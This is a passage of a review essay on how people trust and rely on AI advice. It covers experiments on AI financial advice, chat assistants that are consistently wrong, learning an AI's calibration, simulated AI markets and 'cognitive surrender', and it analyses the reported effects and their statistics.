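In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), the trust people reported even conflicted with what they did. Across three paid experiments with 1,176 participants, people followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than when they came from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Evidently, they had not foreseen how they would respond to the AI's advice. Questions about advisers in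 general may therefore measure an impression of AI that has little influence on people when they consider a particular recommendation.

By contrast, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but valued AI and human advice equally when they were only judging it. For instance, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it. Empathy may matter more for a health plan than for a round of an investment game, which could explain part of the difference.

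PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* covers research in which the feeling that an adviser cared was the main factor in whether people would follow its investment advice, ahead of its judged ability, as the second view predicts. But the participants were responding to scenarios, so they only reported whether they would follow the advice. People tend to answer neighbouring questions consistently, so trust probably predicts these reported decisions better than it predicts actions such as moving a slider or spending money.

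### Changing one without the other

Spillner and colleagues also varied how the AI presented its advice. Half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, while the other half had to give their own answer first. Within each half, some also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction.

Having to answer first made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, which is the opposite of what an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found. It had no overall effect on how much trust they reported. The explanations had no detectable effect on whether people accepted wrong predictions, but combined with the workflow they did affect reported trust:

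| Average reported trust (1 to 5) | Prediction shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| With an explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about university studies also reported more trust without relying on the AI more. If reported trust were the main cause of reliance, their reliance should have been higher too. A designer who tested these four versions only by questionnaire would have chosen the one that included an explanation and had users give their own answer first, and would not have noticed that this workflow led people to accept more errors.

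However, these differences in trust are at most a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If trust affects reliance as weakly as the correlations suggest, the effect would have been hard to detect. Only four of the 15 predictions were wrong, so the result for over-reliance is based on just a few students.

Peters and Scharlau tried to change behaviour by making people more suspicious. They told one group that the AI's errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide even when the errors weren't obvious, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. They told the other group that the AI was very good, made occasional errors and was worth using. The simulated AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, and returned to 90% at the end.

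Peters and Scharlau measured performance as *d*′, a score for how well someone can tell two kinds of picture apart, where 0 means guessing. AI advice raised it by 0.85 in the suspicious group and by 0.89 in the other. They describe this as a slight worsening, but the margins of error overlap, and one of their four sub-experiments showed the benefit they had hoped for. The difference was clearer when they separated right from wrong advice. Suspicious participants gained less from right advice (about 1.4 versus 1.5) and were not reliably better protected from wrong advice. A general warning doesn't help people decide which advice to doubt, so one would expect it to make them doubt some good advice as well.

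Telling people to be distrustful did not clearly lower their trust, so this result is weak evidence that lowering trust achieves little. The suspicious group's trust ratings averaged only 0.17 points lower on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also accepted nearly the same share of the advice, 77% and 78%. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to the disclaimers that chatbots display, and note that a disclaimer shown throughout a conversation reduced over-reliance in an experiment by Bo and colleagues.

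Participants' trust ratings changed when the advice became bad. The paper describes the change as a rise in its abstract and a fall in its conclusion, although a fall is much more plausible. When the advice improved, performance returned to its earlier level, as did people's own estimates of how much they were using the advice, but the trust ratings didn't. As in the forecasting experiment, a lasting change in reported trust had little effect on behaviour.

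In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced good choices by almost 30 percentage points. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), telling some participants that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence, although a disclosed conflict of interest ought to reduce trust more than a general warning does.

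Neither view easily explains this result. A bank's interest in the outcome is a reason to trust its chatbot less, and a calculating person would also have reason to think its advice less likely to be right. Participants may not have connected the disclosure with the advice, or the chatbot's arguments may have persuaded them regardless of who supplied the chatbot.

### What a weak correlation can and cannot show

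It would be easy to conclude from correlations around 0.25 that trust hardly matters. They could also be low because the measurements are bad. Noise in either measure weakens a correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Noise in the measures can explain some of the weakness of the correlation, but probably not most of it. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise. The dermatologists' trust questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.9. If their weight of advice had a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation of 0.24 would imply a true correlation of 0.24/√(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.36, and trust would explain 13% of the variance instead of 6%. A true correlation of 0.7 would require weight of advice to have a reliability of about 0.13, which would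 mean that 87% of the variation between doctors was noise.

The formula doesn't help if a questionnaire consistently measures the wrong thing. Doctors may respond to five statements about believing in a system according to how much they like technology in general, and their answers will be consistent even if they haven't thought about the next lesion. A single question, such as the one Peters and Scharlau used, is easier to repeat but leaves more to each person's interpretation. Peters and Scharlau also asked separately about distrust, and suspected that people had simply reversed their answer about trust. These problems matter for building an aid that adapts to its user's trust.

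Asking people about their trust after they have used an AI probably raises the correlation between reported trust and behaviour. A doctor who has just followed an AI 20 times may infer from this that she trusts it, in which case her behaviour explains her rating. Daschner and Obermaier avoided this problem by asking first, and they found no link for the algorithm until people had seen it perform.

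A lack of variation lowers the percentage of variance that trust explains. Most of the dermatologists barely moved towards the AI's advice, so there was little variation for trust to explain. They also all used the same AI and knew the same figure for its accuracy, so differences in trust could come only from differences between the doctors. If their trust had been twice as spread out, with the same effect for each point, it would have explained about 20% of the variance instead of 6%. The percentage therefore describes this group of doctors with this AI, and is a poor measure of how strongly trust affects any one of them.

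If a study compared aids ranging from nearly useless to nearly perfect, reported trust would probably correlate strongly with reliance. This would not show that trust caused the reliance, since people would both trust and follow an aid more if it was better.

Finally, the correlation may be low because trust is only one of several influences on what people do, along with haste, workplace rules and confidence in their own answers. Lee and See's theory allows for this, but if circumstances can explain any mismatch between trust and behaviour, the theory is as hard to refute as one that can explain any choice by a hidden drawback people had in mind.

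### An experiment that would separate these explanations

An experimenter could let participants learn an aid's accuracy from 50 practice cases, then randomly give half of them a version that offers the same advice in a warmer manner. Some participants would rate their trust before using the advice, some afterwards and some not at all, to show whether being asked about trust, or when they were asked, affected the results. The experimenter would pay participants for estimating the aid's accuracy correctly and for making good decisions, and would count only the cases in which the aid contradicted their first answer.

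| Effect of the warmer manner on reported trust | on believed accuracy | on reliance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | unchanged | rises | trust has an effect of its own |
| rises | rises | rises | people took the manner as evidence of accuracy |
| rises | unchanged | unchanged | the trust people report does not drive their decisions |
| unchanged | unchanged | rises | the questionnaire misses what changed, or trust is not involved |

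Yang and colleagues' online experiment with a banker came closest to this design, but it was far too small. If trust causes reliance as strongly as the dermatologists' correlation of 0.24 suggests, and the warmer manner raises trust by half a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between people), reliance would rise by 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small four times out of five would take about 1,100 people in each group. Peters and Scharlau had little chance of finding an effect of trust on reliance, even if there is one, because they had 131 participants and their instruction hardly changed trust.

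## Do people follow an aid more when they learn it is accurate?

A more direct test of the calculation view is to give people evidence about an aid's accuracy and see whether their behavior changes. Someone who calculates with a limited mind should follow the aid more as the evidence becomes more favorable, though slowly and with mistakes, while someone whose trust is fixed should hardly respond. Few researchers think trust is that rigid, so the more informative results are about which evidence people respond to and what they still get wrong once they have it.

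### Judging an aid without knowing the answers

Often the only evidence people have of an aid's accuracy is whether it agrees with them. A doctor who is sure about a patient may think better of QCancer if its result matches her judgment. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge models this way. In the study, 301 online workers each had help from one of three models in predicting whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again.

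Lu and Yin chose 20 opening cases on which most people were confident of the same answer. Three models were each right in 14 of these cases but matched the popular answer in 8, 14 or all 20. Workers never learned the right answers. The next ten cases were harder, and all three models made identical predictions. Workers whose model had agreed with them most switched to its predictions more often than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. The pattern was similar whether the predictions were right or wrong. Workers also rated the model that had agreed with them most as more accurate, competent and reliable.

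The popular answer was wrong in six of the first 20 cases. The model that always gave the popular answer was wrong in those cases too, while the model that gave it least often was right in all six but wrong in some other cases. Workers therefore relied least on the model whose answers could have corrected their mistakes.

Judging an aid by agreement is not foolish in itself. If a person is right with probability *h*, the aid with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers

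chance that they agree = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

| Person is right | Agreement with an aid that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an aid that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 58% | 82% |
| 70% of the time | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 48% | 42% |

Someone who is nearly always right can identify the better aid by how often it agrees with her. She learns nothing from agreement if she is guessing, and if she is wrong more often than right, the better aid looks worse because it agrees with her less often. Few people are wrong that often across a whole job, but they can be on cases where a common misconception misleads them. Agreement is even more misleading if the aid makes the same mistake.

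In a second experiment with 466 workers, Lu and Yin told people that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases. People's reliance on the model then depended on this figure, and how often it had agreed with them made no detectable difference. We would expect this result if people had been using agreement as a rough guide to accuracy.

People still use agreement as a sign of accuracy with newer systems. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed an AI's advice more when the parts of the AI that used different kinds of data agreed. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed.

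### Chat assistants that are always wrong

A chat assistant can also argue for its answer, which might give people another way to judge it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students answer 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and learned the right answer after each conversation. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about.

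In their last disagreement with the assistant, 95% of students changed their answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. Students had noticed the errors. When asked to rate how often the assistant was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-wrong assistant 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0.

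A strong prior belief could justify trusting an assistant that has just been wrong four times out of four. The trusting user described earlier, who starts as if she had seen 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones, would still expect the assistant to be right 75% of the time after four errors, so she should follow it on a question where she would otherwise be guessing. But a student who had noticed the pattern could have done better by choosing whichever option the assistant argued against.

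Jones and colleagues report that, across four experiments, an assistant's past accuracy did not affect how persuasive it was when people received no feedback. People who received feedback followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time. Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. This fits the view that people act on initial trust until feedback gives them a basis for calculation.

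The students in the experiment without feedback may have been careful even though they failed to spot the bad assistant. For each student, Jones and colleagues had chosen two opening questions that the student had answered correctly and two that the student had got wrong, so every assistant agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The students therefore could not use agreement to tell a good assistant from a bad one, as in the 50% row of the table. They could have identified the bad assistant only by the quality of the arguments.

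A good record also increased people's reliance on language models more than on human advisers. They may have calculated that a machine's performance would be more consistent than a person's, or they may simply have been more inclined to trust machines.

### Learning one's own accuracy

People also need to know how accurate they are themselves. In three experiments, psychology students in Sydney classified mammograms or judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They could use an algorithm that they knew was right 70% of the time on easy and hard images alike. On their own, they were right about 90% of the time on easy images and little more than half the time on hard ones, so the best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on easy images and copy it on hard ones.

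Students did roughly this. In the first experiment, nearly all of them were more accurate than the algorithm on easy images, so they must have overruled many of its mistakes. On hard images they did better with advice than without it, but were right only about 60% of the time, whereas copying the advice every time would have made them right 70% of the time.

In the second experiment, 162 students could request the advice by pressing a key and waiting one second. Half of them made seven requests or fewer in 240 easy trials. Learning about their own accuracy made students use the algorithm more on hard images, where it was useful. Students who had practised on hard images and seen how badly they did requested advice on such images 40% of the time, compared with 30% for those who had practised only on easy ones.

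In the third experiment, some of the 65 students were told outright that using the algorithm on hard images could get them to 70%. These students requested it on 56% of hard images and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted the practice.

They may also have had too little to gain from the advice. In the second experiment, each image was worth about one Australian cent, so advice on a hard image added about a fifth of a cent for a second's wait, or roughly A$7 an hour. In the third, students needed to score above 65% in only two blocks of hard images out of six to earn the full bonus, and 50 of the 65 did. Some of the apparent under-reliance may therefore have been reasonable.

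Unlike the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, many students kept requesting advice after seeing the algorithm make several early mistakes. They already knew it would be wrong 30% of the time, so they learned little from those mistakes.

### Feedback, an explanation or both

*Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) compared two kinds of information that might help people judge an algorithm. In each of 16 rounds, 1,565 online workers guessed the number of dots in a picture, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. Each picture held between about 900 and 3,100 dots. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled the result up to the whole picture. For most workers, all the pictures had more dots in the middle, so the algorithm's estimates were far too low.

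Some workers saw an explanation of this method, with the patches marked on the picture. Others learned the true number of dots after each round. A third group received both, and a fourth neither. Biermann and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which converts into the factor by which a typical final guess was too high or too low:

| Information | Distance from the truth | Distance from the algorithm's estimate |
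|---|---|---|
| Neither | factor of 2.5 | factor of 1.5 |
| Explanation | factor of 3.5 | factor of 2.3 |
| Feedback | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.0 |
| Both | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.6 |

The explanation made people rely less on the algorithm without giving them a better number. Some absurdly low guesses caused much of the harm, but a small effect remained when Biermann and colleagues excluded those guesses. Feedback improved people's guesses, but adding the explanation cancelled the improvement.

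Feedback may have helped without teaching people anything about the algorithm. Someone who has just learned that a picture held 2,000 dots has a good starting point for estimating the number in the next one. Biermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also testing feedback on people who get no advice.

Workers who received no information moved towards the algorithm's low estimates in all 16 rounds. Some eventually noticed the bias, while one thought that the algorithm was overestimating. Following it still made some sense, because it was closer to the truth than their own first guesses in 14 of the 16 rounds. Workers who got only feedback had good reason to rely on the algorithm less, because they had become better than it was, with first guesses closer to the truth in 14 rounds.

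Another 302 workers, who received both feedback and the explanation, saw pictures that alternated between dots crowded in the middle and dots spread evenly. The algorithm was accurate on the even pictures, and workers' final guesses were closer to its estimates on those pictures. Biermann and colleagues conclude that people followed good advice more than bad. However, part of the difference would appear even if workers ignored the advice. For a picture of 2,000 dots, a worker who ignored the algorithm and guessed 1,900 would be 100 away from an accurate estimate and 900 away from an estimate of 1,000. Measuring weight of advice would have avoided this problem.

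The experiment gives better evidence on whether trust in the algorithm carries over from one kind of picture to another. Workers who had seen the algorithm do well on even pictures followed it no more closely on crowded pictures than workers who had seen only crowded ones. They seem to have judged the algorithm separately for each kind of picture.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

Some aids give a confidence level with each answer. Reliable levels would help users decide when to follow the aid, but many AI systems are overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people learn to correct for this. Its 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had chosen as the most common and its confidence in that choice. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were in fact equally common,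 so only the AI's confidence could help them.

The AI was right half the time, but Li and Steyvers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy:

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
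| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which people translate the AI's reported confidence into their own estimate of its accuracy. The model uses log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.

log odds of estimated accuracy = *b* + *w* × log odds of reported confidence

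Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers every estimate, and *w* is how strongly the person responds to the AI's confidence. After each round, the model subtracts the estimated accuracy from the result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then multiplies this difference by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the product to *b*. It changes *w* in the same way, but also multiplies the change by the log odds of the reported confidence, so *w* changes more when the confidence is far from 50%.

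On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. They took a reported confidence of 50% to mean 65%, and 90% to mean 89%. If the AI then made a mistake at 90% confidence, a participant with the average learning rates in the overconfident group would take 90% to mean 82% and 50% to mean 55%.

By the end, people with the overconfident AI took a reported confidence of 60% to mean about 32%, while people with the underconfident AI took a reported 40% to mean about 80%. Baseline trust, as Li and Steyvers call it, had fallen in the first group and risen in the second, which is how an estimate of accuracy should change. The model predicted 75% of individual judgements.

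Reversed confidence was much harder. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in this group were right at most 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. On average, the people who failed ended with *w* close to zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, but had not begun to treat it as a sign that the AI was wrong. Those who succeeded ended with *w* at −2.15.

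According to the model, the successful group changed *w* about 30 times faster after the AI made a mistake. This difference describes the failure but doesn't explain it. High confidence usually goes with accuracy, so a person may reasonably want more than 50 rounds of evidence before concluding the opposite, although other participants needed fewer.

The experiment made it easy to learn how accurate the AI was. Participants got immediate feedback, and an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. Participants also had no answer of their own, so the results show that people can learn how accurate an AI is, but not that they will act on that knowledge when it means giving up their own answer.

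### Choosing between aids and choosing an aid over oneself

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied 330 people in a simulated market for AI systems. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review themselves or handed the decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers designed good systems to be right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the participant's group. The systems changed every round, but the number of bad ones stayed the same. Participants earned ten pence for each right answer and saw after every round whether the decision had been right.

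Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. In a market with four good systems and six bad ones, all four good systems and two of the bad ones had a high label. Choosing a system with a high label therefore raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%.

| Bad systems out of ten | Expected accuracy of a random system | Expected accuracy of a system with a high label | Bad systems chosen without labels | Bad systems chosen with labels |
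|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92% | 85% |

Someone who picked at random among the systems with high labels would choose a bad one 12.5%, 33% or 75% of the time, depending on whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. With three or six bad systems, participants did at least about as well as this. Erlei and colleagues say that participants with labels chose bad systems 15 percentage points too often when six were bad and 55 points too often when nine were. They seem to be comparing these choices with the number of bad systems with high labels as a share of all ten. But a sensible buyer chooses only among the systems with high labels, and the same bad systems make up a larger share of that smaller group. Compared with random choice from that group, people used the labels well.

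They were much worse at deciding whether to use a system at all. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, a person should always use the market if three systems are bad, use it only with labels if six are, and never use it if nine are. With the labelled and unlabelled groups combined, participants handed over about 60%, 48% and 33% of their decisions in the three markets. Labels had no detectable effect on how often participants did so, but labels raised earnings by about 1.2 right answers in ten with three bad systems and 0.8 with six, because people chose better systems.

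In a market with nine bad systems, another 30 participants saw enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They used the market for only 58% of their decisions. As a result, they lost an average of 147 of the experiment's coins, the value of about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may overrate their own judgement or want to keep control.

A calculating person should give an aid's accuracy as much weight when choosing between the aid and her own judgement as when choosing between two aids. The Sydney students also used their algorithm in the right cases but not often enough. One possible explanation is that people can easily compare two aids' accuracy labels but have no such label for their own judgement.

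### How much evidence it takes

The number of results a calculating person needs depends mostly on how different the possibilities are. Suppose she starts out thinking that an aid is equally likely to have either of two levels of accuracy, and wants to be 95% sure which is right. Bayes' rule gives the approximate number of answers she has to see checked:

| The aid is right | The alternative is that it is right | Answers needed |
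|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 15% of the time | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 60% of the time | 32 |
| 80% of the time | 75% of the time | 420 |

Four conversations are more than enough for a student to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, unless the student starts with a strong belief about it. But a doctor who learns the outcome of one referred patient a week would need more than eight years to tell 80% accuracy from 75%, and the developers would probably change the formula before then.

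The same arithmetic makes some of the failures in the simulated market look less serious. Participants without labels had to work out the share of bad systems from their results. Telling three bad systems from six would take about 29 rounds of using the market, nearly the whole experiment. Telling three from nine would take only about six rounds, so failing to do that is harder to excuse. Participants' estimates of the number of bad systems hardly improved, and were too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were. Participants who made most decisions themselves would also have learned little, since they saw results only for the systems they used.

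Other mistakes persist even with frequent feedback. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict the chance that couples would want a second date. Feedback increased the weight people gave to an AI's advice more reliably than explanations did, but their predictions became only slightly more accurate. Some people revised their predictions past the AI's figure, and others moved away from it. People relied on the AI much less in later cases after they had taken its advice and then found that their own first guess was better.

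A single outcome is poor evidence of whether a probability estimate is accurate. If an AI correctly gives couples a 70% chance of saying yes, three in ten will still say no. People who lower their opinion of the AI after each no are responding to luck. They are using evidence of accuracy, as the calculation view expects, but giving a single case too much weight.

In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), participants played rock–paper–scissors for 50 rounds at a time with advice from an algorithm. After each round, they saw how they would have done if they had made the opposite choice about whether to follow the advice. They used the algorithm less after it made early mistakes and more after it had early successes. But people who had rejected the advice tended to reject it again, while those who had accepted it reacted to the result. This difference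 is harder to explain as calculation, because both groups had seen whether the advice was good, and a calculating player should have learned the same from it in either case.

It is still unclear whether people hold back from following an aid because they overestimate their own accuracy or because they prefer their own answers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, gave participants no feedback and found no learning overall. It proposes giving people feedback about the AI's accuracy, their own, or both. If overconfidence is the problem, people who learn how often they are wrong should follow an accurate aid more.

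A further experiment could test directly whether people prefer their own answers. Participants would answer a set of cases and return a week later to choose between two sources of answers to the same cases, one right 55% of the time and the other 90%. The less accurate source would be each participant's own earlier answers, but only half of the participants would know this. All of them would see both accuracy figures and be paid for right answers. If those who knew which answers were their own chose them more often than the others did, they would be giving up money to follow themselves, and more evidence about the aid's accuracy would probably not change their minds.

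## Do stakes, effort and time pressure change reliance?

If a person calculates whether to rely on an aid, then stakes, effort and deadlines should change how much she relies on it, even when her beliefs about its accuracy stay the same. Such a doctor might accept an aid's diagnosis of a rash without checking, but she would look harder when it rules out a tumour. She would check less of everything when she was tired or her waiting room was full. If she instead trusts the aid without thinking, these factors should make little difference.

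The two predictions are hard to tell apart when people think highly of an aid. Someone who believes an aid is right 98% of the time should put no more than 20 pence worth of effort into checking a £10 decision, since a check can help only in the other 2% of cases. Doubling the stakes raises that limit to only 40 pence, so she may still accept all of the aid's advice, just as she would if she had stopped thinking.

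### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer, and the researchers counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know". Some participants could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that people rarely write about online, so the model nearly always made up a wrong answer.

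In the first experiment, participants without the AI said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, while those who could ask it said so to 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". In one experiment, this rule appeared only at the start. In the other two, it appeared with every question, and one of these also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask.

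| Experiment | Share of questions | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | Right answer | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Rule repeated | "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| | Right answer | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| AI's answer always shown | "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| | Right answer | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

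When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered almost every question but gave correct answers about a third as often as people without it. They were also much more confident. In the experiment that stated the rule once, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question, averaging 76 with the AI and 30 without it. People who say "I don't know" presumably report little confidence, which explains part of this gap. But even if all of them had reported 0, the rest of the group without the AI would have averaged only about 36.

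Stakes restored between a third and two fifths of the lost accuracy. They also restored about a fifth of the lost "I don't know" answers when the rule appeared with every question, but almost none when it appeared only once. With stakes, confidence among people with the AI fell by about two points, which could be due to chance. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase "I don't know" answers more among people without the AI than among people with it, but the increases were similar.

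In the experiment that repeated the rule, people without the AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions. People with the AI lost about 36 cents, equivalent to most of the 30 pence they were paid for taking part.

### Was it a mistake to answer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, a calculating person should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. Participants with both the AI and stakes reported an average confidence of 74, so answering was the right choice by their own estimate. Their error, like that of the workers Collins defended, was in the belief they acted on.

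The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on Monica's vehicle but were often right on the other questions, so someone used to models like these would have had some reason to expect a good answer.

How often people asked for advice is harder to explain as calculation. Where they could choose whether to ask, stakes lowered the average number of requests from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. Asking took a click, and a person who thinks the advice is probably right has more reason to look at it when money depends on the answer, since she can still ignore it. Perhaps stakes led people to search their memories first and find the answer, or made them suspect a trap. In either case, the payment rule gave them no new evidence about the AI, so a fixed estimate of its accuracy can't explain the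 change.

The drop in right answers suggests that some participants missed answers they would otherwise have found. They may have abandoned an answer they had already thought of, or never tried to think of one. The experiments can't show which happened, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice. The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. The researchers accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, so a participant who guessed vaguely could score a point, while one who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" presumably could not.

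Film trivia is also hard to check by reasoning, since thinking harder doesn't help someone who never noticed the uniform. Participants could have searched the internet, but the researchers didn't record whether they did. Because the AI was almost always wrong, the study could show only the harm that advice does. Good advice would also have reduced "I don't know" answers, but that would have been an improvement.

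### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the advice was right on seven puzzles from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. People who had the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%.

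People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident overall (77% compared with 65%), and their confidence did not clearly fall as they met more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, as distinct from offloading, in which a person uses a tool but keeps reasoning.

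The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. So some of the people who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway.

People with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, five points more than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If they had used a more or less accurate chatbot in the same way, access would have helped them as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be adaptive, or even optimal, when the system is better than the person.

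People who trusted AI more, or who found thinking harder, were more likely to follow its wrong advice. One standard deviation more trust multiplied the odds of following it by about 3.5, which would raise a person's chance of doing so from 80% to 93%. One standard deviation more fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, cut the odds to less than a quarter, which would lower that chance from 80% to about 48%. Trust and fluid intelligence were only weakly related, so they probably influenced people separately.

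People with high fluid intelligence behaved much as we would expect if they were calculating, because working out a puzzle takes them less effort. They may also notice wrong answers more often. The result for trust is larger than most correlations in earlier experiments would suggest, but participants rated their trust after the puzzles, which may have inflated the link.

### Money and feedback together

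In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone could use the chatbot on all puzzles except one, placed at random, which measured how well they did alone.

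| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20% | 42% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 88% | 92% |
| Solved, working alone | 42% | 64% |
| Solved, chatbot set to be right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved, chatbot set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |

People rejected wrong advice more often and followed right advice at least as often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. A general warning did not produce this improvement in Peters and Scharlau's experiment.

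But the bonus and feedback protected people less than the gain in accuracy suggests. Without them, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with working alone. With them, it lowered accuracy by 19 points, because people working alone had improved even more. The margins of error are too wide to say that the damage grew, but there is no sign that it shrank. Much of the gain in accuracy came from people solving more puzzles themselves, and they would have solved still more if the chatbot had not misled them.

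Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A rough calculation suggests that feedback mattered more. A participant who thinks the chatbot is right 85% of the time, and is sure she could solve the puzzle herself, gains 15% of 20 cents by checking, or 3 cents. If she values her time at $12 an hour, that is worth nine seconds of thought. If feedback convinces her that the chatbot is right only half the time, checking is worth 10 cents, or 30 seconds. The lottery ticket would add something to both figures. Payment alone gives her little reason to check an assistant she trusts. Marcoccia and colleagues, who used payment alone, found smaller changes, though their questions were also much harder to answer by thinking.

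### Choices that arithmetic could settle

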